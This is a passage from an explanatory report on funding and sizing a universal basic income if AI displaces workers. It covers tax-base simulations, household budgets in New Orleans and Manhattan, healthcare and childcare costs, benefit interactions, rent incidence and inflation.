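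Replacing existing support reduces the losses in this model, whereas it caused many of the losses in the OECD simulation. The two results are compatible because Daruich and Fernández remove a flat transfer of about $1,600 per person in 2000 prices, so people gain less from the new payment but also pay less tax. Their model leaves out most of the detail of real benefits, such as extra money for lone parents, so it can't show which households would lose out. Simpler administration wouldn't save enough for today's adults to gain from the policy, as it would have to save a quarter of the cost of all public employees.

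#### Taxing purchases instead of wages

The results depend most on which tax funds the payment. With a tax on purchases, every generation gains on average, and 60% of adults are in favour. That tax would have to rise by 36 percentage points. If shops passed the increase on in full, $12,000 would buy about a quarter less than before, so comparing the payment with the poverty line without adjusting for higher prices would overstate its value.

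The gains come from the tax rather than the payment. Daruich and Fernández also simulated raising the tax on purchases and using the money to cut taxes on wages instead of paying a basic income. Adults then gained nearly 3% and later generations 14%, about twice as much as with the basic income. So a basic income funded by taxing purchases leaves people better off than today's American tax system does, but worse off than the same tax increase used to cut wage taxes. The published paper's abstract describes the losses from a basic income as robust to several ways of funding it, which is true only by the second comparison.

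Other economists have reached different conclusions with similar models. Daruich and Fernández discuss two, by Conesa and colleagues and by Luduvice, in which a basic income of similar size makes people better off in the long run. Both models fund it by taxing purchases, and neither includes parents' investment in their children. In a third, by Guner and colleagues, a basic income produces no gain, but replacing means-tested benefits with a negative income tax produces a tiny gain of 0.06%.

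The models make a strong case against funding a payment of this size mainly by taxing wages. They don't show that all redistribution is harmful, and Daruich favours more targeted spending, such as on early childhood education. Gustavo Ventura, an economist at Arizona State University, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that recent macroeconomic research shows UBI is "generically a bad idea". That is too sweeping, because the results depend heavily on which tax funds the payment.

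### What if AI takes the jobs?

All of these simulations describe economies in which most people work and wages provide much of the tax revenue. Suppose AI takes over the work of the couple who earned $104,000 in the two-household example. The gross cost of the three payments is still $36,000, but a 30% tax on earnings now raises only $4,800, all from the single woman, and the net cost rises from $7,200 to $31,200. The country may still produce just as much, but the couple's former earnings now go to whoever owns the AI, as income that a tax on wages does not cover.

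A microsimulation based on past surveys misses this problem because its households still have the jobs they held when surveyed. Researchers could remove some of those jobs and rerun it, but they would have to assume whose jobs disappear and who receives the profits, and most of the uncertainty about AI is in those two assumptions.

Daruich and Fernández simulated job loss by raising the risk of losing work, especially for people without a degree, until 15% of jobs had disappeared over 24 years. This slightly reduced the average loss that a basic income caused for adults alive at the start, from 5.9% to 5.7%. For people born much later, the loss grew from 22% to 31%, because fewer workers had to fund the same payment through even higher taxes.

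This is a useful warning if a sizeable minority lose their jobs and governments keep relying on taxes on wages. It is much less informative about the loss of most paid work. The economists kept total output roughly constant by making the remaining economy more productive, but did not work out who would own the gains from automation. They also note that they did not design the model to explain automation.

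*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that once AI can do every essential task, wages will gradually stop being people's main source of income. Most income would go to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots. If this is right, the 21% fall in working hours would matter far less.

The fall in saving could still matter, because Growiec and colleagues expect the supply of computers and robots to limit how fast such an economy grows. Many households today save out of their wages, and a basic income gives them less reason to. If a few wealthy owners did most of the saving instead, a payment of $12,000 would hardly affect how much they saved, but the taxes that funded it might.

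## Would it cover housing, healthcare and childcare?

A basic income of $12,000 a year would be expensive to fund, but people with no other income could not live on it. It would cover a third of a single adult's basic budget in New Orleans, a fairly cheap city, and a fifth in Manhattan. A payment set at the official poverty line would not cover rent and food in New Orleans. Healthcare is the hardest cost to predict, because a family that loses its insurance might pay almost nothing for care or more than its whole basic income.

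### Three standards of adequacy

The lowest standard is the official US poverty line. For 2026 it is $15,960 a year for one person, $21,640 for two and $33,000 for four (Federal Register, 2026). A government economist first calculated the line in the 1960s by multiplying the cost of a minimal diet by three, and officials have since raised it in line with prices. It is the same in every state except Alaska and Hawaii, even though rent for a small flat is three times as high in Manhattan as in New Orleans.

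A household budget is a stricter test because it adds up what a family would have to pay for its basic needs in a particular place. One widely used version, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Living Wage Calculator (MIT, 2026), covers eight basic needs plus taxes (Living Wage Institute, *Living wage technical documentation*, 2024). The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank, publishes similar budgets for a "modest yet adequate" standard of living. In its *Budget factsheets*, EPI describes them as a more accurate measure of economic security than the poverty line.

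The replacement rate compares the payment with the earnings a person has lost. It measures how much a household would have to cut back, but not whether it could live on its remaining income.

A payment can pass one of these tests and fail another. Payments of $12,000 per adult put a couple above the poverty line but leave a single adult below it, because the line assumes that couples share rent and bills. A single adult who loses a part-time job that paid $12,000 would have all of her earnings replaced and still be poor. A payment of $15,960 would put a single accountant exactly on the poverty line but replace only 21% of $75,900, the typical salary in business and finance jobs in New Orleans.

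### Household budgets in two cities

The table uses MIT's 2026 budgets for New Orleans and Manhattan, rounded to the nearest $100. The single parent has a three-year-old, although MIT's budgets don't vary with a child's age. The first payment is $1,000 a month for each adult and nothing for children. The second equals the poverty line for a household of that size. The budgets leave out taxes because people living on either payment alone would owe little.

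| Household | Housing | Healthcare | Childcare | Everything else | Total per year | Share covered by $1,000 a month per adult | Share covered by a poverty-line payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult, New Orleans | $11,900 | $3,200 | $0 | $20,400 | $35,500 | 34% | 45% |
| Single adult, Manhattan | $35,500 | $4,700 | $0 | $21,600 | $61,800 | 19% | 26% |
| Single parent, one child, New Orleans | $16,400 | $9,100 | $8,700 | $28,900 | $63,100 | 19% | 34% |
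| Single parent, one child, Manhattan | $40,900 | $11,200 | $16,600 | $31,900 | $100,500 | 12% | 22% |
| Couple, two children, New Orleans | $16,400 | $10,300 | $17,000 | $43,800 | $87,600 | 27% | 38% |
| Couple, two children, Manhattan | $40,900 | $12,700 | $32,000 | $49,900 | $135,500 | 18% | 24% |

Neither payment covers half of any of these budgets. At $1,000 a month, the single parent has the smallest share of her budget covered, because she has a child's costs but only one adult's payment. Adding half a payment for each child would raise the share covered in New Orleans from 19% to 29% for her and from 27% to 41% for the couple.

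MIT designed these budgets for people with jobs, so they may be too high for people without jobs. An unemployed person doesn't commute, for example, and transport is $7,500 of the single adult's budget in New Orleans. But even if she spent nothing on transport, a poverty-line payment would cover only 57% of the rest of her budget. Her rent and food alone cost about $16,600, which is $600 more than the payment.

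Some places are cheaper than New Orleans, but probably not cheap enough for a basic income to cover a family's needs. Texas 2036, a policy group, estimates that a typical family needs to earn $58,153 a year in the cheapest county in Texas and $90,635 in the most expensive. Two payments of $12,000 would come to 41% of the lower figure.

### Housing

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) estimates a Fair Market Rent for each area every year. About 40% of standard homes that people have recently moved into rent for that much or less, including most utilities. LendingTree's *Fair Market Rents Have Risen More Than 35% Since 2022* lists the latest figures for the 50 largest metropolitan areas. The Fair Market Rent for a one-bedroom home is $2,729 a month in New York and $1,040 in Oklahoma City, the lowest of the 50, so a monthly payment of $1,000 would not cover it in any of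 them.

Five years earlier, $1,000 would have covered the one-bedroom rent in 17 of the 50 areas. The average rent has since risen by 38.5%, so if a law fixed the payment in dollars, it would soon cover less of a tenant's rent. A poverty-line payment of $1,330 a month would now cover the rent in 12 of the areas but leave little for anything else. In Houston, it would leave $69.

American housing policy usually treats rent as affordable if it takes no more than 30% of a household's income, which is $300 on an income of $1,000 a month. By the same rule, a tenant in New Orleans would need a full-time wage of $25.60 an hour, or about $53,000 a year, to afford a two-bedroom home, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Out of Reach* (2026). In the MIT budgets, rent would take half of the New Orleans couple's poverty-line payment and 76% of the single parent's. In Manhattan, rent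 would exceed the payment for all three households.

These comparisons assume that each household rents its own home, but people could share. Two single adults in a two-bedroom home in Oklahoma City would pay $632 each instead of $1,040. A universal payment suits sharing because it goes to each person and does not shrink when people move in together.

Pilots don't have this advantage. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes a Ms Weeks, who lived with her toddler and received about $1,300 a month from a pilot in the San Francisco Bay Area. After her grandfather died, her mother and sister moved in, so one payment helped to support four people. Under a universal scheme, her mother and sister would have received their own payments. Three adults with $12,000 a year each would have $36,000, which is above the poverty line for a household of four.

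People could also leave expensive cities, especially if AI had removed the jobs that drew them there. A single adult who moved from Manhattan to New Orleans would save about $23,600 a year in rent, nearly twice the $12,000 payment. But some people would have to leave relatives who look after their children, and if many people moved to the same cheap places, rents there would probably rise.

### Healthcare after a job ends

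Most working-age Americans get health insurance through a job, their own or a relative's. Employers' plans cover 154 million people under 65, according to the *Employer Health Benefits 2025 Annual Survey* (2025) from KFF, a health policy research organisation. When the job ends, the insurance usually ends too.

Workers see only part of what this insurance costs. The average family plan costs $28,303 a year, and a plan for one person costs $9,804, according to KFF's latest survey (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*). Workers pay an average of $7,471 towards a family plan, and their employers pay the other $20,832 (KFF, 2026, *Workers Now Pay $7,471 on Average Annually for Family Health Coverage*).

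The federal law COBRA lets most laid-off workers keep their employer's health plan for up to 18 months, but they must pay the whole premium plus a fee of up to 2%. For an average family plan, this comes to about $2,400 a month, more than the $2,000 a couple would receive from a basic income of $1,000 each. A single person would pay about $10,000 a year, leaving $2,000 of a $12,000 basic income.

The healthcare costs in the table assume that an employer still pays most of the premium. If the New Orleans couple had to pay all of it, their healthcare costs would triple, from $10,300 to about $31,200. Raising the payment with inflation would not solve this, because family premiums have risen by 28% since 2021, compared with about 23% for consumer prices.

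But few people living on a basic income alone would pay these prices, because most could get Medicaid. Obamacare Facts' *2025 Federal Poverty Guidelines (For 2026 Coverage)* explains that adults in most states qualify if their income is at most 138% of the poverty line. On the 2026 line, that limit is $22,025 for a single adult and $45,540 for a family of four, well above both payments. In Louisiana and New York, the households in the table could therefore get care for little or nothing if they had no other income, although fewer doctors accept Medicaid than private insurance.

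Texas and a minority of other states have not extended Medicaid to most adults without children. People there can get subsidies for private insurance only if their income is between 100% and 400% of the poverty line. A single Texan on $12,000 a year would be too poor for the subsidies and would not qualify for Medicaid. With a payment of $15,960, or $330 more a month, he would qualify for the subsidies and could get affordable insurance.

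Even where Medicaid is available, most adults who qualify through the wider income limit will have to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month from January 2027, under a law Congress passed in 2025. Some groups, such as parents of young children, are exempt. A displaced worker could therefore receive an unconditional basic income but lose Medicaid for not completing enough hours.

### Benefits that count the payment as income

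These Medicaid calculations assume that the government would count a basic income as taxable income, as it does Alaska's dividend. The payment would then count toward the Medicaid income limit, so a single adult receiving a poverty-line payment could earn only about $6,100 a year before losing Medicaid. Above that she could usually get subsidised private insurance, but she might have to pay part of the premium and a larger share of her medical bills.

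Disabled people could gain almost nothing from a basic income. Supplemental Security Income, for disabled and older people with very little money, pays up to $994 a month. The payment falls by a dollar for each dollar of unearned income above the first $20. A basic income of $1,000 a month, if counted as unearned income, would reduce the maximum payment to $14 and leave the recipient $20 better off.

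Subsidised tenants would lose less, but an extra $1,000 a month would still raise their share of the rent by about $300. Tenants with housing vouchers usually pay about 30% of their income in rent, and the voucher covers the rest. HUD calculates its Fair Market Rents partly to decide how much help to give these tenants, according to its *Fair Market Rents for the Housing Choice Voucher Program*.

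The OpenResearch trial avoided these problems. American tax law does not treat gifts as income, so its donated payments did not count towards the Medicaid limit, and the organisers left out people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing. This was right for the participants, but it meant the trial tested cash on people who could keep nearly all of it. A universal payment would also go to the people the trial left out.

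Congress could exclude the basic income when setting eligibility and payments for every other benefit. Recipients would then keep the full $1,000, but the government would save nothing on those benefits. An advocate can't fairly subtract such savings from the policy's cost and also promise that nobody will lose other support.

### Childcare

Care for one child cost an average of $13,184 in 2025, according to *Child Care Prices Rival Major Household Expenses* (2026) by Child Care Aware of America, a national childcare organisation. This is a third of the median income of a single-parent household and more than the whole $12,000 payment. In the MIT budget for New Orleans, care for two children costs slightly more than the family's housing.

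A parent who has lost her job can look after her child herself, so she needs less paid care. Without childcare, the single parent's budget in New Orleans drops from $63,100 to $54,400, and a poverty-line payment covers 40% of it instead of 34%. For the couple, the share rises from 38% to 47%. If AI removed most paid work, many families would save this money, and grandparents and other relatives would have more time to help.

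Parents need childcare again when they try to get back into work. At the average price, care during a nine-month full-time course would cost about $9,900, or 46% of a poverty-line payment for a parent and one child. Care for job interviews can be hard to arrange because interviews come at short notice and take only a few hours, while many childcare centres sell places by the week or month.

Parents may also struggle to regain a childcare place they have given up. Child Care Aware of America's *Child Care in America* found that childcare supply was not keeping pace with families' needs in 2025. Some parents might therefore keep paying for a place while unemployed so that they could accept a job offer. New York City offers free preschool to many three-year-olds, which would greatly reduce the Manhattan parent's bill, but a school day is shorter than most working days.

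The childcare problem is therefore worst if AI causes temporary unemployment or lasting job loss for a minority, because retraining makes sense in those cases. A basic income set on the assumption that parents would stay at home could keep them there, because they couldn't afford childcare while they retrained.

### A displaced office worker with a mortgage

Office workers are among those most often expected to lose jobs to AI, and many earn several times what a basic income would pay. The table uses MIT's typical salaries for two groups of office workers.

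| Lost job | Yearly salary | Replaced by $12,000 | Replaced by $15,960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support, New Orleans | $41,680 | 29% | 38% |
| Office and administrative support, New York | $57,030 | 21% | 28% |
| Business and finance, New Orleans | $75,900 | 16% | 21% |
| Business and finance, New York | $114,110 | 11% | 14% |

These rates are slightly too low, because people pay tax on a salary but would pay little or none on a basic income of this size. An office administrator in New Orleans takes home about $35,100 of her $41,680 salary, so a $12,000 basic income would replace about 34% of her take-home pay.

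The drop is harder to manage for someone with a mortgage. A single finance worker in New Orleans who earns $75,900 and owes $200,000 on a new 30-year loan at 6.5% interest would repay $1,264 a month, a fifth of the salary. After a layoff, a basic income of $1,000 a month would fall $264 short of the repayments, before property tax, home insurance or food. A poverty-line payment would cover the repayments and leave $66 a month.

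Unemployment insurance would help for about six months in most states. After that the borrower could sell the house, but a small rented flat would cost about $990 a month, almost all of a $1,000 payment. Selling would also be harder if AI had put many people in the same city out of work, because they might all try to sell at once. Some borrowers would owe more than their house was worth.

Couples are better protected if only one of them loses a job. If two office administrators in New Orleans each earn $41,680 and one is laid off, their two basic incomes total $24,000, or 58% of the lost salary. But with the flat 50% tax used as an example earlier, the partner who still works would pay back $20,840 of that to help fund the scheme. If both lost their jobs, they would keep the full $24,000, but it would replace only 29% of their combined salaries.

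### The same test in Britain

Britain's equivalent of the MIT budget is the Minimum Income Standard. Researchers at Loughborough University, working with the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, ask groups of ordinary people to agree on what a household needs for an acceptable standard of living, then price the list. In the 2025 edition, a single adult outside London had to earn £30,500 a year to meet the standard, which leaves about £25,500 after tax.

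A basic income of £1,000 a month would cover 47% of that amount, and covering all of it would take about £2,125 a month for each single adult. The 47% is a larger share than $1,000 covers in New Orleans, but a pound is worth more than a dollar, so the difference does not prove that British people need less.

The clearest British advantage is healthcare. Taxes fund the National Health Service, and people who lose their jobs keep the same right to treatment. They pay some charges, such as those for dentistry, but no premium. An American who lost her job and kept her employer's plan would need about $10,000 a year for premiums. A British worker could spend the whole basic income on rent, food and other bills.

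Existing benefits could still cancel most of the gain. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, falls by £1 for every £1 a claimant receives in most kinds of unearned income. Suppose an unemployed tenant receives about £425 a month for living costs and £600 for rent. If the government applied the usual rule to a basic income of £1,000 a month, her Universal Credit would fall from £1,025 to £25. Her total income would not change, though she would no longer have to look for work to receive most of it, which might matter a lot to her.

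### A floor beneath other income

Many supporters of basic income intend it as a floor that people would supplement with wages, savings, a partner's income and public services. On this view, comparing $12,000 with a full household budget is the wrong test, just as it would be wrong to call a child benefit a failure because a child can't live on it.

This is a good defence when low-paid work is still available. Food preparation and serving jobs in New Orleans typically pay $26,960 a year. If a laid-off office administrator took one and also received a $12,000 basic income, her income before tax would be $38,960, or 93% of her old salary, compared with 65% without the basic income. The extra tax that funded the scheme would reduce her gain, but she could still take a worse-paid job far more easily than if she had only its wages.

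The defence fails when people have no other money to add to the floor. If AI removed most paid work, the restaurant job might not exist, or hundreds of people might apply for it. Savings would run out, and couples could no longer rely on one partner's wage. The payment would then have to replace a full income instead of supplementing one. The budgets above suggest that, for a single adult, it would need to be two to three times as large in New Orleans and four to five times as large in Manhattan.

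A basic income also fails to cover these needs if the government abolishes other support to pay for it. A disabled tenant in New Orleans who receives the maximum Supplemental Security Income gets $11,928 a year, along with Medicaid and perhaps a housing voucher. If a basic income of $12,000 replaced all three, she would gain $72 a year in cash but lose her health insurance and her help with the rent.

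## Would higher prices absorb the payment, or would AI make goods cheaper?

The household budgets above use today's prices, but a national basic income could change those prices. If rents and shop prices rose as much as incomes, recipients would be no better off. Elon Musk instead expects AI to make goods so cheap that the government can pay everyone a high income. A payment funded by taxes would probably cause little general inflation, but landlords would take part of it by raising rents wherever homes are scarce. AI could make many goods much cheaper, though landlords might take some of those savings too.

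### New money and taxed money

General inflation is a rise in the average price of everything people buy. A particular price, such as rent, can rise while the average stays the same. How much a basic income would add to general inflation depends mostly on where the government gets the money.

In the two-household country used earlier, the single woman receives $12,000 and the couple $24,000. Suppose she spends 90 cents of each extra dollar and they spend 70 cents. If a tax on earnings funds the payments, a net $7,200 moves from the couple to the woman. She spends $6,480 more and they spend $5,040 less, so total spending rises by $1,440, or 1.2% of the country's earnings. If the government creates the money instead of taxing anyone, spending rises by $27,600, or 23%. Firms could not produce that much more in a year, so they would raise their prices.

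A central bank could offset the 1.2% with slightly higher interest rates. But if the tax led people to work less, there would also be fewer goods to buy, which could push prices up.

Even without general inflation, the tax would move spending from richer households to poorer ones, who buy different things. Bakeries can bake more bread within days, so its price would not stay high for long, but a city needs years to add flats and cannot add land, so rents could stay high for longer. In *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?*, the basic income advocate Widerquist expects housing costs to rise where people gain more from the payment than they pay in tax, and to fall where they gain less. Rents would therefore not rise everywhere, but they would rise for the poorer tenants whom the policy is most meant to help.

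### How much would landlords take?

Economists have studied this question mainly for housing subsidies. The answer depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which people cut back on housing when rents rise by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which owners and builders provide more of it. The standard formula is:

Landlords' share of a subsidy = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

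A subsidy makes housing cheaper for tenants, so they try to rent more of it. If builders can add homes, the extra demand mostly leads to new construction. Otherwise, tenants bid against one another and rents rise.

*The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply* (Saiz, 2010) uses satellite data on water and steep slopes to estimate how much land American cities can build on. It estimates that the long-run elasticity of housing supply is about 0.66 in San Francisco and above 3 in the least constrained inland cities. The table uses these two figures and an assumed demand elasticity of 0.7 to estimate how much rents would rise if every tenant's after-tax income rose by $400 a month. It assumes that tenants have $4,000 a month, pay $1,500 in rent and want 5% more housing when their income rises by 10%. Since $400 is 10% of $4,000, the percentage rise in rent is 5% divided by the sum of the supply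 and demand elasticities.

| | City that builds easily | City that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 3 | 0.66 |
| Landlords' share of a housing subsidy | 19% | 51% |
| Rise in monthly rent after a $400 cash payment | $20 | $55 |
| Landlords' share of the cash payment | 5% | 14% |

Landlords take a much smaller share of the cash because tenants spend most of it on other things. The share would be larger at first, before builders could add homes. If no new homes were built, the rent would rise by $107, just over a quarter of the payment.

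The contrast between the two cities may be too sharp. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) found that Atlanta, Dallas and Phoenix, which once built very quickly, were by the 2010s adding homes about as slowly as the expensive coastal cities. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, found that between 2000 and 2020 a given amount of income growth was followed by the same growth in house prices and in the number of homes, whatever a city's estimated supply elasticity. Rents followed the same pattern. Furth objects that a city's total income growth depends on how easily it can build, which Louie and colleagues reject in *Response to Furth (2025)*. While that dispute continues, the formula is more useful for explaining why landlords gain than for predicting how much they would gain in a particular city.

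### Prices after large cash payments in Kenya

The best experimental evidence on overall prices comes from *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022). Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money and how many villages in each area would receive it. In the 12 months when GiveDirectly paid out the most, the payments equaled about 16% of a year's output in the villages that received them.

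The prices of 70 products, checked every month, rose by an average of 0.1%. Even when payments were at their peak, the estimated rise was below 1%. This suggests that local businesses were able to sell more instead of just raising prices. Households that received nothing were spending 13% more a year and a half after the payments began, mostly because they earned more in wages.

Egger and colleagues suggest that many businesses had spare capacity. In the typical shop or workshop, the owner was the only worker, and businesses outside farming averaged 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind twice as much grain without charging more.

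A rich country with low unemployment has less spare capacity than the Kenyan villages had. The money in Kenya also came from donors abroad, and the villages were a tiny part of the national economy, so traders could bring in goods from elsewhere. Prices have risen further in more isolated places. Egger and colleagues cite a Mexican programme where cash raised prices noticeably only in remote villages, and one in the Philippines where protein-rich foods became 5% to 7% more expensive.

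Land was the possible exception in Kenya. Residents' estimates of land prices were 9% to 14% higher where more money arrived, but the rise was not statistically significant, and land rents showed no clear change. If AI put many people out of work, a rich country would also have many idle workers and half-empty shops, so a basic income might raise output there too, though it would not increase the amount of land in cities.

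### What housing subsidies did to rents

Estimates of the share of a payment that landlords take through higher rents range from almost nothing to more than three quarters. In the early 1990s, France opened housing benefit to all low-income households, including students. *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?* (Fack, 2006) found that each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents. Many students used the money to leave their parents' homes, and builders did not add enough housing to keep up with demand.

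Over a longer period, builders did respond, but only for the smallest flats. *The Long-Term Impact of Housing Subsidies on the Rental Sector* (Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien, 2022) compares similar towns on either side of a rough population threshold, above which tenants get €15 to €40 a month more in subsidy. For homes with three or more rooms, the higher subsidy was still raising rents between 2000 and 2016. For one-room flats, it no longer raised rents significantly after the 1990s, and the number of flats grew. Where rents did rise, tenants without the subsidy paid more too.

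*The Inflationary Effect of Housing Benefits in France Remains to be Assessed*, a paper by the government inspectorate IGEDD, questions the French results. It notes that a reform in 1999–2001 cut some students' benefit by about €40, and that their rents did not fall significantly afterward.

British estimates differ just as widely. In *The incidence of UK housing benefit*, Gibbons and Manning (2006) estimated that landlords bore between 60% and two thirds of the loss from housing benefit cuts in the 1990s by accepting lower rents. In *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*, Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2019) found that tenants bore about 90% of the short-run loss from cuts that affected about a million households in 2011 and 2012.

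Brewer and colleagues offer a convincing way to reconcile the two. Landlords lost more where the old subsidy had paid for more housing than tenants seemed to need, such as a whole flat for a single adult under 35. Those tenants could move somewhere smaller, so landlords had to lower the rent to keep them. A family whose home is barely big enough can't downsize, so it has to pay more of the rent itself. In the formula, the single adult has a higher demand elasticity. This may also help explain the high French figures, because students can choose between renting a flat and living with their parents.

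In the United States, raising the maximum rent that housing vouchers cover by $1 raised rents by 46 cents over six years but improved the quality of the homes and neighbourhoods by only 5 cents' worth, according to research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute. *The incidence of housing allowances* estimates that rents in Finland rose by only about one cent for each extra euro of allowance.

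### Why cash is different

A tenant with an American voucher pays nothing extra when the landlord raises the rent, as long as it stays below the maximum. A tenant with a basic income who finds a flat that is $200 cheaper keeps the $200, so she has a good reason to refuse an increase. A basic income would also go to the tenant, whereas IPP's *Housing benefits* explains that French landlords can easily tell that a student receives a subsidy and that most get the money directly from the government.

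Universality also has a disadvantage. Landlords whose tenants have a smaller subsidy can often let to someone who never had one, but when everyone gets the same payment, more tenants can bid for each home. A basic income would also be much larger than most housing subsidies, so rents could rise a lot even if they absorbed only a small share of it.

Minimum wage increases are a closer comparison because workers can spend the money on anything. *Do Landlords Respond to Wage Policy?* (Bowdle, 2025) tracked rents in 4,666 American apartment buildings. A 10% rise in the minimum wage raised rents by 0.31% within two months, or less than $5 on a rent of $1,500. In cheaper buildings the rise was 0.53%. Both effects then faded. Bowdle suggests that landlords may have brought forward increases they would have made anyway.

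Other researchers have found a larger effect. A Japanese study that Bowdle cites estimates the rise at 2.5% to 4.5%. Penn State's *Higher minimum wage may reduce rent defaults but raise rent payments* describes an American study in which tenants missed fewer rent payments for three months, until landlords raised rents enough to take some but not all of the extra pay.

OpenResearch's *Housing Access and Retention* reports that recipients in its trial spent $52 a month more on rent than the control group, about 5% of the extra $950. The trial was too small to change rents across a city, so the $52 is what recipients chose to spend on additional housing. They would probably spend more if the payment were permanent, since they could commit to a bigger flat and more young adults could afford to leave home. Still, the trial and the minimum wage evidence suggest that landlords would take a modest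 part of a basic income, well below the 78% that Fack found for French housing benefit.

### Musk's "universal high income"

In April 2026, Musk called for a "universal high income" paid through federal cheques. He said it would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase output far faster than the money supply grew. According to *What Would Henry George Say?* (Dramé, 2026), he has also argued that the government must issue dollars to people to avoid "massive disinflation". In June, Fortune (2026) reported Musk's prediction that robots would make so much that they would "run out of things to do for humans".

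The basic logic is sound. If output grows by 10% and spending grows by 4%, average prices fall by more than 5%, so the government can create some money without causing inflation. But paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about 11% of GDP. Americans hold money equal to roughly 70% of a year's output, so funding the payment with new money would increase the money supply by about 16% in the first year. If they kept holding the same share, output would also have to grow by about 16% to keep prices level, and no large rich country grows nearly that fast. The required growth rate would fall as the economy grew, but only if the payment did not grow with it, and Musk wants the payment to provide a high income.

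Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, considers Musk's forecast possible but "wishful thinking" as a way to pay for a basic income every year. He argues that the government would eventually have to tax richer people so that they spent less. Such a tax is the safer plan because it would work with or without the robots.

### Where would the savings go?

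Musk's argument is about average prices. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) instead examines the price of goods in fixed supply, such as land. In its model, people buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply, and everything else.

Suppose a tenant has $3,000 a month and spends $2,000 on goods that robots can make, $500 on land (the part of his rent that pays for the location) and $500 on everything else. AI halves the price of the robot-made goods, and he buys the same amount as before. He now has $1,000 to spare and splits it equally between land and everything else. Other people do the same, but the amount of land is fixed, so its price doubles. He now pays $1,000 for the same location, so half of his savings goes to the landowner.

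If he responds to the lower price by buying twice as many robot-made goods, he still spends $2,000 on them, so he has no more money to offer for land and its price stays the same. If he buys even more, he has less left for land and its price falls. In Song's model, the rent on scarce things therefore rises only if people's total spending on automated goods falls, which a lower price per item doesn't guarantee.

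This is a problem for Musk, who expects people to run out of things to ask robots for. If they did, each further price cut on robot-made goods would leave them more money to bid for land, so Song's model predicts that land rents would rise.

Landowners can also bid more for land than tenants because they have rental income as well as cash. In the example, this leaves the tenant with half as much land as the average person, both before and after the price cut. A universal payment would reduce inequality in cash but would not remove the landowners' advantage.

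Song's numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out construction, migration and job losses. It also assumes that firms compete, so that lower costs lead to lower prices. If a few companies controlled the robots, they could keep prices high and take the savings as profit. The model is most useful for testing the claim that abundance would make everything cheap, and it gives a clear reason why land might be an exception.

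### Housing, care and medicine after automation

Robots could make tall buildings much cheaper, but top-floor homes and land next to Central Park would still be scarce. Musk was more optimistic when someone asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, replying that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Cheaper construction would lower rents most where land is cheap and local rules allow building. AI might also reduce demand for central locations if fewer people commuted to an office. A homeowner with a fixed mortgage would gain less from falling prices, because her repayments would stay the same.

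Care by people could become more expensive even as goods become cheaper. William Baumol, whose 1967 work Song cites, explained why. Suppose a factory worker and a childcare worker both earn $20 an hour, and the factory worker makes 10 shirts an hour, at a labour cost of $2 each. New machines let him make 40, and his wage doubles to $40, so a shirt now costs $1. Nurseries have to raise pay to about $40 too, or their staff will leave for the factory. But a childcare worker can still look after only a few children, so an hour of care now costs as much as 40 shirts instead of 10.

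This depends on the factory still hiring workers. If AI removed a minority of jobs and wages rose in the rest, childcare and nursing would probably become more expensive, and a basic income would buy less of them. If AI removed most jobs, many people would compete for care work, and wages there could fall. A generous basic income would limit that fall, because people who could live without a wage would turn down the worst-paid jobs.

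Medical treatment includes work AI could make cheaper, such as reading scans, and nursing, which is harder to automate. Musk claims, according to Fortune, that within five years AI will help people get better care than is available now. Better care would not necessarily lower bills. If a scan cost half as much and doctors ordered three times as many, spending on scans would rise by half. Patients might be healthier, but their insurance premiums would not fall.

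These uneven price changes would make a basic income hard to adjust for inflation. Suppose a tenant receives $1,330 a month and spends $990 on rent and $340 on everything else. Rents then rise by 20%, while all other prices fall by half. Her costs rise slightly, to $1,358. But for an average household that spends a third of its budget on rent, prices fall by about 27%. If the law tied the payment to that average and allowed cuts, she would receive about $975, which is less than her new rent of $1,188.

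## Who would pay if wages are no longer the main tax base?

Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing work, so the layoffs that made a basic income necessary would also shrink the funds available to pay for it. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income tax supplied about 49% of American federal revenue, payroll taxes about 35%, and corporate income tax only 11%. Individual income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and business profits, but most of it comes from wages. In Britain, income tax and National Insurance contributions together supply roughly two fifths of public revenue.

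AI could create new income worth many times the lost wages. Whether that income could fund a basic income depends on which country its owners report it in and how heavily that country taxes it.

### A public budget after displacement

Suppose a country has 100 workers who each earn $60,000 a year, and business owners who make a total of $4 million in annual profit. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. AI then replaces 20 of the workers. Output stays the same, so the $1.2 million those workers earned goes to the owners as profit, and the government pays each displaced worker $12,000 a year.

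| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $6,000,000 | $4,800,000 |
| Profits | $4,000,000 | $5,200,000 |
| Tax on wages | $1,800,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Tax on profits | $600,000 | $780,000 |
| Payments to displaced workers | $0 | $240,000 |
| Left for everything else | $2,400,000 | $1,980,000 |

The government now has 17.5% less for schools, hospitals and everything else. Paying $12,000 to all 100 people would take more than half of its revenue.

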